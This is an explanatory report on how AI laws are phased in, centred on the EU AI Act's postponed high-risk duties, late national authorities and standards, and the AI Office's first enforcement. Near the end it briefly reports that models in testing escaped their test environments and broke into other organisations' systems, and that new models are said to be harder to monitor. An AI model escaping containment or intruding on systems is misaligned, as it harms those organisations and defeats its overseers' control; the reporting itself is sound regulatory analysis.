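# Phasing in AI laws: when duties start and when regulators are ready

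## What has to be in place before a new law can be enforced?

Phasing in a law means starting it in stages. A legislature passes the law, creates or names an authority to enforce it, and sets later dates for when companies must begin to comply and when they can be fined. Most laws on new technology start this way because, when they pass, no authority has the staff, tests or detailed rules to enforce them. Legislators have ordered and spaced the stages differently for data protection, finance and artificial intelligence (AI).

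### Four dates in the life of a law

Enactment is the adoption of a law by the legislature. Entry into force is the day the law begins to exist legally. In the European Union (EU), that is the twentieth day after publication, unless the law sets another date. The application date is the day a given duty starts to bind the people and companies it covers. The enforcement date is the first day on which an authority can investigate and penalise a breach of that duty. One law can have several application dates, because its duties can start at different times.

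Suppose a country passes a Hiring Software Act, which requires companies that sell software for ranking job applicants to test it for bias. A new Software Authority will enforce the Act.

| Date | Stage | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March 2030 | Enactment | Parliament adopts the Act. |
| 21 March 2030 | Entry into force | The Act exists in law. The government can appoint the Authority's head, who can start hiring. No seller has to test anything yet. |
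| 1 March 2032 | Application | Sellers must test their software. The Authority can answer questions but cannot investigate or fine. |
| 1 September 2032 | Enforcement | The Authority can open investigations and impose fines. |

The gap is the time from enactment to the enforcement date, which here is 30 months. The last six months are a grace period, when the duty binds sellers but penalties do not yet apply.

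An authority created by a law cannot exist before the law does. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for people who draft EU laws, therefore lets drafters set a law's application date after its entry into force, so that new bodies can start work first. It also tells them to do so wherever people need time to meet their new duties. *FAQ n.19112*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes what may happen between the two dates. National authorities can prepare certificates under the new rules, and even issue them early, but the certificates have no effect until the application date. EASA treats that date as the enforcement date too, which is reasonable in aviation because national authorities already exist. Where a law needs a new authority, that authority may not be ready to enforce it by the application date.

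### The EU AI Act in outline

Many of the examples in this field come from the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council (the member governments) adopted in 2024. The Act bans some practices, and since a 2026 amendment these include offering systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. High-risk AI systems are those used in listed sensitive areas such as education and justice (Annex III) and those that serve as safety components of regulated products (Annex I). Their providers must manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and monitor performance after sale. Transparency duties include marking AI-generated content. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, can perform a wide range of tasks. They are subject to separate duties on documentation and copyright, and the most capable also need risk assessments.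 Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that national market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market, while only the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the AI Office's remit to most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

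The Act also deliberately delays enforcement of some duties. Under *Article 113*, providers of general-purpose models had to meet their duties a year before they could be fined for breaching them.

### The parts of regulator capacity

Regulator capacity is everything an authority needs to act on a breach: a legal designation, powers, a budget, technical staff, procedures, standards and guidance, and, in some fields, outside assessors. A legislature can designate the authority and grant its powers by passing a law. It can also approve a budget quickly, though it has to keep renewing it. Hiring staff, developing standards and getting assessors in place can take years.

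Designation means naming the body responsible. *Article 70* of the AI Act requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves outside assessors. This is the easiest step and takes few resources, but governments still have to agree on whom to name. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 states, according to Marcelin. The list might omit states that had chosen an authority without notifying the Commission, but designation was still behind schedule.

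A regulator can have broad legal powers but lack the staff to use them. Under EU law, market surveillance authorities overseeing AI can demand documentation and datasets, read source code under certain conditions, inspect premises unannounced, take products apart, order a withdrawal from the market and impose fines (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that a statute can create a duty yet leave its operation to later rules, and that mandates and budgets decide whether anyone can carry it out. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a study of misinformation laws, also concludes that formal powers do not by themselves indicate enforcement capacity, but its dataset has no consistent figures on staff, funding or caseloads, so it cannot measure how much those things matter.

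The UK's preparations for online safety regulation show how much time and money this work can take. In 2020 the government chose Ofcom, the existing communications regulator, to enforce a planned law on illegal content and content harmful to children. The National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023) reports that Ofcom estimated in July 2020 that it would need almost 350 extra staff. It had 346 in place by March 2023, roughly on schedule. Hiring them took more than two and a half years, even though Ofcom already had offices, managers and a payroll. By then its estimate had risen above 450, partly because the bill had expanded in scope. Ofcom had spent about £56 million by the end of the 2022–23 financial year and expected the total to reach £169 million two years later, before it collected any fees from the companies it would regulate. The government covered the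 early costs by letting Ofcom keep money from radio licences. Funding for 2024–25 was still unsettled when the auditors reported.

Regulators with enough money may still struggle to hire. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 57 regulators of energy, communications, transport and water in 31 countries in early 2021. More than a quarter needed the executive's approval before hiring staff, and many had trouble finding well-qualified people for certain posts.

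Recruitment is harder in AI because regulators compete for staff with the companies they regulate. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office, $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. The company figures are rough because they come from salary-reporting websites, but the gap is far too large to be explained by that. The AI Office had still hired 125 of a planned 140 people by late 2025, so low pay probably limits the expertise it can attract more than the number of people it can hire. Regulators also need a great deal of computing power to test advanced models. The AI Act does not make clear where the AI Office should get it, whereas the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

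Procedures are the rules for opening a case, requesting information, hearing the company's defence and setting a penalty. An authority without them risks losing in court even when the company broke the law. Legislators can write the main ones into the statute and often leave details for later. When the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office more systems to supervise, it specified how the office should inspect and fine companies, and let the Commission set rules on limitation periods and access to case files afterwards.

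Standards and guidance turn a general duty into something a person can check. A law may require a system to be accurate, but engineers and inspectors need to know how to measure accuracy. The European Commission describes standards as helping companies to understand what to do and authorities to know what to check. Those who follow a harmonised standard, which is an officially published European technical standard, are also presumed to comply with the law. These documents take a long time to write. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and the first came out in October 2026, with the rest still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. A finished standard may also leave the hardest judgement open. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the standard on accuracy sets out metrics and methods but no threshold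 that a system must reach.

A regulator may have to publish guidance before it can enforce a law. Ofcom had to consult extensively and produce more than 40 codes and other regulatory documents. The National Audit Office reported that Ofcom would not be able to enforce the duties on online services until the relevant codes were published.

Outside assessors are independent organisations that examine a product before it goes on sale. The AI Act requires them only in limited cases, such as some biometric systems and some regulated products. A state must first name its notifying authority, which then vets applicants. An applicant can assess products only once it has become a "notified body". Citeline's *EU Notified Body Designation Process*, a trade-press report, said vetting and designation under the EU's medical device rules would likely take about 20 months. Using existing assessors is quicker,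 and the Digital Omnibus lets bodies that already assess certain regulated products assess the high-risk AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

### Authority first, duties first, or both together

In a regulator-first order, the authority is working before the main duties apply. Companies then have someone to ask, guidance can reflect what the authority learns from them, and breaches can have consequences from the first day. In *Recital 179*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the AI Act's articles, the legislators justified the original high-risk schedule by saying that the system of authorities and assessors should be running before the general application date. The drawback is that the public goes without the duties in the meantime. A regulator that starts early may also prepare for a law that then changes. The Online Safety Act became law in October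 2023 (Public Accounts Committee, 2023), three years after Ofcom began preparing for it. During that time, ministers and Parliament added duties on fraudulent advertising and children's access to pornography, and changed core duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults.

In a duties-first sequence, companies must comply before the regulator is working. Legislators choose this when they think the conduct is too harmful to stay legal while the regulator hires staff. A legal duty can have some effect without a regulator, since many companies obey the law anyway and courts can take a breach into account. Recital 179 of the AI Act uses this argument for the Act's bans, which applied six months before the provisions on penalties. The legislators wanted the bans to influence "other procedures, such as in civil law", but acknowledged that the bans would not have their full effect until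 they could be enforced. They also brought forward the duties on general-purpose models because the technology was developing and being adopted quickly.

The remaining option is to start the duties and their enforcement on the same day. Everyone has one date to remember, and no duty goes unenforced. This works best where an experienced authority only has to learn new rules, as in aviation. It can easily fail with a new authority, because everything needed for enforcement has to be ready by that day. If the standards or the staff are late, the government must either move the date or let the duties begin without effective enforcement.

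### Why companies need time too

A company has to find out whether the law covers it, work out what the duties mean for its products, change those products and keep records to prove it has done so. The first task alone can involve many companies. Ofcom initially estimated that more than 100,000 online services could fall under the new rules, most of them based overseas and unfamiliar with Ofcom.

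*Making digital regulation work*, an article on a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, estimates that implementing a single technical standard takes 6 to 12 months. The study drew on interviews with 23 European AI providers, and companies that want a delay have an interest in a high estimate. About 35 standards were then under consideration for the AI Act, but multiplying that number by the time per standard would be a mistake, because a company could work on several at once. Still, even if a standard takes only six months to implement, one published a month before the application date is of little use to a company that has waited for it. The *Joint Letter* from Digital SME, which represents smaller technology firms, asked the Commission not to enforce the high-risk duties until at least six months after all the standards, guidance and supervised test environments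 were in operation.

Both companies and the authority therefore need the preparation period, and companies cannot start part of their work until the authority and the standards bodies have finished theirs. The Hiring Software Act, for example, allows two years between enactment and application. If the Authority spends 12 months hiring and another 9 writing guidance, sellers have 3 months left to use it. If the guidance is 3 months late, the Authority has had the full two years and sellers have no time left. A large seller with its own testing team might be ready within the first year, while a small one may need the finished guidance before it can begin. An extra six months helps the small seller only if the Authority does not use them up. Legislators can also relieve sellers directly through a legacy exemption, which leaves products already on the market outside the new duties until they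 change significantly.

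## Why did the EU postpone its rules for high-risk AI?

The EU postponed its high-risk rules because preparations were late. Most member states had not finished naming the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the standards bodies had not finished the standards that companies planned to follow. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. Its supporters argue that nobody could have applied the rules properly that August. Its opponents reply that governments excused their own lateness and left the people the rules protect worse off.

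### The timetable before and after

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The Digital Omnibus did not change the 2025 stages, but it postponed the high-risk duties and added a stage in December 2026.

| Date | Original timetable | Timetable since July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans apply. | No change. |
| 2 August 2025 | States must have named their authorities. Duties on general-purpose models apply. Penalties start, except for those models. | No change. |
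| 2 August 2026 | Annex III high-risk duties and transparency duties apply. The AI Office can fine providers of general-purpose models. Every state must have a regulatory sandbox running. | Transparency duties and the AI Office's fining power start as planned. The high-risk duties and the sandboxes move to later dates. |
| 2 December 2026 | Nothing scheduled. | A ninth ban applies, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 must mark their output. |
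| 2 August 2027 | Annex I high-risk duties apply. General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply. | The deadline for older general-purpose models stays. Sandboxes must be running. |
| 2 December 2027 | Nothing scheduled. | Annex III high-risk duties apply. |
| 2 August 2028 | Nothing scheduled. | Annex I high-risk duties apply. |

The European Union delayed the duties for Annex III, which covers uses such as exam scoring, credit scoring and software that ranks job applicants, by 16 months. It delayed the duties for Annex I, which covers AI safety components in products such as medical devices, by 12 months. It also took machinery out of the AI Act's ordinary high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

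The gap between enactment and enforcement was already long before the postponement. The legislators enacted the Act on 13 June 2024, so the original timetable left just under 26 months before anyone could enforce the Annex III duties and just under 38 months for the Annex I duties. The postponement extended these periods to just under 42 and just under 50 months.

On paper, this order put regulators first. States had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, a year before the Annex III duties and two years before the Annex I duties. The European Commission's current text of Article 70 also requires states to give those authorities enough money, infrastructure and permanent staff, with expertise in AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. Even a state that named its authorities on time would have had to prepare them quickly. Ofcom, already a large regulator,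 needed more than two and a half years to hire about 350 people.

### How many states named their authorities?

MLex's *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities* reported that the Commission was urging governments to speed up before the August 2025 deadline, but many missed it. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 national contact points. An April copy of the list, on the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marked three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) with an asterisk because the national decision still awaited final adoption.

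The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how states implement the Act, used a different measure and got a slightly higher number. On 17 June 2026, it found that nine states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Another 12 had named one of the two, announced a choice or drafted a law. Six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

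Eight states were on the Commission's April list and nine had designated both authorities, but only five did both: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta had designated both authorities but were missing from the list. Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain were on the list without having designated both.

The two groups differ because naming an authority takes several steps. A government designates the authority in a law or decree and notifies the Commission, which considers the notification and then adds the contact point to its list. Each step can cause delay. For instance, Slovenia's law had been in force since November 2025, but the Commission still marked its decision as pending in April 2026. The list covers only contact points for market surveillance, so a state can appear on it without having a notifying authority.

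The most recent mapping, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), counts bodies instead of states. It recorded 72 bodies with a role under the Act on 1 September 2026, across the 27 member states and three neighbouring countries, including 41 market surveillance authorities and 28 notifying authorities. These totals do not show how many states are ready, because some states name one body and others name many, such as Ireland, which designated 15 market surveillance authorities. The mapping also assigns a governance model to Austria and Belgium, though neither had formally appointed an authority as of June, so a body listed in the database may not have legal powers.

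The best recent count is therefore nine states with both authorities, though the number is probably higher by now. Poland's lower house passed its implementing law on 11 June 2026 and sent it to the upper house. The German cabinet had approved a bill in February, but it still had to go through both chambers of parliament. At least 21 of the 27 states missed the deadline. Eighteen still lacked one or both authorities in June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and at least three of the other nine (Finland, Italy and Slovenia) were two to five months late.

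Setting up one authority early does not guarantee that a country will have the others ready. Spain created a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the AI Act had passed, yet in June 2026 its choice of notifying authority was still only a proposal in a draft law. Denmark used existing bodies, and its law took effect on the day of the deadline. This comparison favours existing bodies, but it covers only two countries, and the Netherlands, which also plans to use existing regulators, did not publish its draft law until April 2026.

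It is harder to tell whether the authorities have enough staff than whether states have named them. Article 70 required each state to report to the Commission by 2 August 2025 on its authorities' money and staff, and on whether they were adequate. A state that had not chosen an authority by then could hardly have reported on its staff. The Commission passes these reports to the AI Board, a group of national representatives, but the Article does not require anyone to publish them. The public record therefore shows which authorities exist but gives no national totals for their staff working on AI.

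### Why were the standards late?

Work on the standards began before the Act passed. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission formally requested the standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act passed, and later drew up another request based on the final text. The Longterm Wiki lists the subjects the standards cover, which include risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

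The drafters missed target dates in April and August 2025. The first draft standard, on quality management, went out for public comment only on 30 October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The presumption of compliance starts only when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, which it did on 14 October 2026, almost 41 months after the request.

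Adam Leon Smith predicted that the standards would not be adopted before 2026, and gave several reasons. The timetable was tight from the start. JTC 21 has to reach consensus among an unusually large and varied membership. Some of the requirements had no established practice to write down, so the committee had to work out what good practice would be. Standards for other EU laws have also run late. The EU could therefore have expected a delay, but it set fixed application dates that left no room for one.

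CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector, and as one part of a wider set of standards. A quality management system is how a company assigns responsibilities, follows procedures and keeps records. The standard does not settle the hardest questions. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants could follow it in full and still not know how to measure whether its rankings are accurate.

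Under the original date, companies would have had to comply from 2 August 2026 without any harmonised standard that gave them a presumption of compliance. The new date helps only if the remaining standards arrive well before it. Implementing one standard takes 6 to 12 months, according to the German AI Association's study. For the Annex III duties, a company that needs the full year had to have the standard by 2 December 2026, while one that needs six months can wait until June 2027.

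These standards are voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it meets its duties under the Act. The Commission can also adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules, where standards are missing. Those specifications were late too, as was the guidance that might have filled the gap, so the standards committee was not solely responsible for leaving companies without technical instructions.

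### How did the postponement become law?

The Commission proposed the change in November 2025. Cullen International's *17 November* (2025), a weekly digest, reported a delay of up to 16 months. The Commission wanted the rules to start once the standards and other support were ready, or by a set date at the latest, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates.

Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the regulation on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. One European Parliament page gives 29 May as the adoption date, but this is probably a mistake, because the regulation's footnotes list the June votes.

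The legislators had to shorten the usual waiting period for the postponement to take effect in time. Under the standard twenty-day rule, the regulation would have entered into force on 13 August, after the high-risk duties had already applied for 11 days. Companies had known since November that a delay was likely, but they could not rely on it until the last week of July, so cautious companies had to keep paying for preparations that less cautious ones could put off.

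The legislators gave their official reasons for the postponement in two of the regulation's recitals. In recital 2, they wrote that standards and national systems for governance and assessment were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In recital 40, they added that the delays to standards, common specifications, guidance and national authorities would "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the high-risk duties and could raise costs so much that keeping the August 2026 date was not justified.

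Both recitals focus on the costs to companies. They describe delays in setting up authorities as a source of extra cost and difficulty, although these delays are also one reason why people would have gone unprotected even if the original date had been kept. Neither recital estimates the harm that high-risk systems might do during the extra months. The legislators said they wanted to make implementation easier without lowering the level of protection, which is hard to reconcile with a delay unless the duties would have achieved nothing in that time.

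The regulation also sets new deadlines for the Commission. By 1 August 2027 it must publish guidelines on how the Act fits with existing product law, and by 2 August it must specify which of the Act's duties can be limited because product law already covers them. Guidance on how to monitor a system after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties start. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have its supporting measures ready "in due time", but if it is late again, the duties will still start on the new dates unless the legislators change them.

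### Was postponing the right response?

The best argument for the postponement is that companies cannot meet some duties with confidence until someone settles the technical details. Without a standard, a company has to choose its own test for accuracy or robustness. It may then have to repeat the work when the standard arrives, which is hardest for small companies. Digital SME had asked for a six-month buffer after the standards were finished. Recital 40 adds that, without common guidance, authorities in different countries might interpret the duties differently. The same system could then pass in one country and fail in another.

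The argument is weaker for duties that depend little on standards. A provider can keep records, write instructions for its customers and design the system so that a person can overrule it without waiting for an agreed metric, though perhaps imperfectly. But the Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of their providers and users together, without separating those that need technical standards from those that mostly need effort.

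The EU's data protection bodies raised a similar point in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported simpler rules but were concerned about delaying the core high-risk duties while AI was changing quickly. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as those on transparency.

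A supporter of the full postponement could answer that the duties work together, since records are of limited use to an inspector who has no benchmark to judge them by, and that a law is harder to follow when it starts in many small pieces. That is a fair objection to splitting the duties across a dozen dates, but it is less convincing against splitting them into two groups, because the Act already has separate dates for bans, general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Omnibus itself includes a narrower delay, which gave generative AI systems already on the market four extra months to start marking their output, while new ones had to do so from 2 August 2026.

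The legislators could also have let the duties start and delayed only the penalties, as the Act did for general-purpose models. Companies would then have been legally required to try to comply, and customers could have asked them for evidence. But a careful company would have borne costs that a careless competitor could have avoided for more than a year.

Civil society groups opposed the delay because it leaves people exposed to systems that the EU has already classified as high-risk. Some critics also doubt that readiness was the real motive. Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang of the New York Times interviewed more than 20 people and found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, alongside limits on staff and budgets (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Omnibus gives the critics some support, because it also narrowed the definition of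 a safety component and softened the duty to train staff in the use of AI, and neither change was needed to give standards bodies or governments more time.

The EU's stated reasons were true even if its motives were mixed. Standards were missing in August 2026, and most member states lacked one or both authorities. The missing standards were a good reason to delay the duties that depend on them. The missing authorities were a weaker reason, because governments control when they name an authority, and naming one is the easiest part of the preparation. The evidence supports a postponement, though probably a narrower one than the EU adopted.

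### Did late states escape the consequences?

Critics of the postponement can object that governments missed a legal deadline without penalty, while the people protected by the law lost 16 months of protection. When a state fails to name an authority, the Commission can open an infringement procedure, which starts with a letter of formal notice and can end in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission mentions this possibility on its page about market surveillance authorities, but by early December 2026 it did not appear to have opened a case against any state for failing to name its AI Act authorities.

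The Commission has sent letters to states under other laws, much faster in some cases than in others. States had to name coordinators for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by 17 February 2024. The Commission sent letters to six states on 24 April, nearly ten weeks later, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency. Three had named no coordinator, and the other three had not given theirs the necessary powers. Agence Europe also reported that the Commission sent letters to 18 states, two-thirds of the EU's members, over the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing.

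Enforcement of the Deforestation Regulation was much slower. States had to name authorities by 30 December 2023, but EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that the Commission sent the first letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland almost three years later. Those states have two months to reply, after which the Commission may issue a reasoned opinion, the next formal step. On this evidence the Commission could have acted on the AI Act by the end of 2025, but an infringement procedure can easily take longer than the year between the Act's two original deadlines.

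Faster proceedings would probably not have kept the August 2026 date. Even if all 27 states had named their authorities on time, the standards would still have been missing and companies would have had a strong argument for delay. Late states were one cause of the postponement, but perhaps not a necessary one. The objection is stronger as a point about incentives. The Council, made up of the governments that had to name the authorities, approved a regulation that cited their delay as a reason to postpone the duties. Governments that expect this to happen again have less reason to meet the next deadline.

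The 16-month delay applies to Annex III systems, while the delay for Annex I products is 12 months. Some people may wait longer because of the legacy exemption for systems already on the market when the duties start. Keeping the original date would not have brought 16 months of full enforcement.

By September 2026, the original timetable would have required providers of software that ranks job applicants to manage the risk of bias and document how their systems work. A rejected applicant in Italy, which had named its authorities, could have complained to one of them. In Austria, which had named none as of June, no market surveillance authority would have enforced these duties unless the government appointed one over the summer. The postponement removed the duties in both countries, so applicants in Italy probably lost more than those in Austria. Both groups can still use data protection and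 discrimination law, but the Commission's overview of the AI Act describes existing legislation as insufficient for the problems AI can cause.

The delay also weakens the authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen. All 27 member states have designated these authorities, which can request the documentation that companies keep under the Act. Providers of high-risk systems do not have to produce most of that documentation until the duties apply. The Omnibus also routes these requests through the market surveillance authority, so in a state that has not named one, a fundamental rights body has nobody to ask under the AI Act, though it keeps any powers it has under other laws.

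The Omnibus did not change the Article 70 deadline of 2 August 2025 for states to name their authorities. A state without authorities therefore remains in breach, and the Commission can act against it before the high-risk duties begin. If the Commission sent letters in January 2027, states would have to reply by March, about nine months before the Annex III duties start. A state that named its authority in response would have those nine months to hire staff and write procedures, less than the original timetable allowed.

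## What did the EU AI Office do in the year before it could enforce?

The postponement did not change the rules for general-purpose AI models, so their providers had a grace period from 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026, during which the AI Office could not investigate or fine them. The Office spent that year talking with companies, hiring staff and preparing its procedures. For most of that year, it knew only what companies chose to share, and the larger ones were slow to share information. It sent its first formal requests for information 22 days after its powers began, which is quick for a new regulator.

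### What started in 2025, 2026 and 2027

Since August 2025, providers releasing a new general-purpose model have had to publish a summary of its training content, in addition to meeting the duties on documentation and copyright. The most advanced models may pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. Their providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents.

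In the first year, the Office could ask companies about all this but could not make them answer. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers the Office gained in August 2026 as a sequence of steps. For example, if the Office doubts that a company has properly tested whether its model can help people hack into computer systems, it can demand the test reports and other documents under Article 91. If those are not enough, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. Under Article 93, it can then require the company to reduce the risk or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. The company can first offer commitments, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

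Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined for refusing a request for information even if it has broken no other rule.

Older models have until August 2027 to comply, so a model released in July 2025 has two years longer than one released that September. The gap between enactment and enforcement is just under 26 months for new models and just under 38 months for older ones. The later deadline matters less as companies replace their older models, but until then the Office has to establish which date applies to a model before it can act on it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises providers to work out the date for each model and document their reasons.

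### A year of voluntary cooperation

The Office supervised providers mostly through "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discussed with them how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's official question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls these talks a "first tool of choice" and says they will continue, and may intensify, from August 2026. Companies knew to expect this approach because the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, summarised in SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, said that providers of new models were to collaborate informally with the Office's technical staff.

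The talks relied heavily on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document whose three chapters describe how a provider can meet its duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reported. Meta still has to comply with the Act. The Commission said it would trust signatories more and send other providers more requests for information, but the extra requests meant little until the Office could demand an answer.

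Cooperation was uneven. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). This information included the summary of training data, which the Act had required for new models for more than seven months. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, recalls the Office's approach that year as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Both accounts are plausible, since a company can have friendly meetings with a regulator without sharing much information.

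The Office also needed companies' consent to examine their models. In May 2026, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had offered access to a model but that talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, KFGO reported. The Commission wanted access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. The same spokesperson said the Commission would "ensure" it got access, if needed, once the Office's powers started in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic agreed in June after months of EU requests, Stan reports. The approaching deadline may have helped, in which case the powers had some effect before they applied. But if Anthropic had refused, the Office would have had to wait until August.

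Some preparations finished only just in time. The Commission adopted the procedural rules for evaluating models and running enforcement cases on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the powers began, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that can alert the Office to systemic risks, had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement started, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office had also appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to support its model testing. It also invited bids for outside technical help, including with evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

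By then the Office had opened three reporting channels. Anyone can use the complaint tool to report a suspected breach by a provider of AI systems that the Office supervises. People who work with AI providers can report violations securely through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on another company's model can report that model's provider. These channels could make the Office less dependent on what providers disclose about themselves, though the Office has not published how many reports it has received through them.

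### How many people work at the AI Office?

Reports from July 2026 give very different figures for the Office's staff, mostly because they cover different groups. The smallest figure in the headlines, 36, is for one unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A Commission official gave Soares figures for the whole Office and for two of its six teams.

| People | What the figure covers |
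| --- | --- |
| 145 | The whole AI Office, according to the Commission official |
| 38 | The AI safety team, according to the same official |
| 34 | The regulation and compliance team, according to the same official |
| 36 | The unit that evaluates models, according to Stan |
| About 35 | Everyone working on enforcement, as estimated by Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement |
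| 38 more | Extra posts that the Commission has proposed |

The unit of 36 and the team of 38 may be the same group counted at different times. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote that the EU was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring companies, but according to Soares, the Commission had only proposed these extra posts, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's account is more specific, so the Office probably started enforcing without them.

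The Office had 125 staff in late 2025, so it grew by about 20 people in the months before its powers began. Its safety and compliance teams together have 72 people. Ofcom had 346 people in place for online safety seven months before its law passed, although it expected to oversee far more companies. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

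The Office's workload was growing too. The wider remit it received under the Digital Omnibus also includes AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission also became responsible for any outside assessment that a system under the Office's supervision needs before sale. If a national authority asks the Office to act against a system it supervises, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

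In recital 29 of the Omnibus, the legislators wrote that the Commission should give the Office adequate staff, money and technical resources, including enough permanent employees with technical expertise. This strengthens the case for more staff, but the legislators named no figure and left funding to the EU's normal budget process.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Office faced a difficult case as soon as it could enforce. In July 2026, days before it gained its powers, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 31 July Anthropic said its models had broken into three other organisations during tests.

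It started with a much wider inquiry, sending formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The questions covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Mätzler adds that providers of the most advanced models had to answer further questions about their extra duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take "all the necessary steps" to make companies comply, in a statement quoted in French in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*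 (2026).

Virkkunen said the Commission did not send requests to some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This rewards companies that cooperated during the grace period and saves staff time. It also means the Office still relies on information that some companies gave voluntarily, and the public does not know which ones.

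In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

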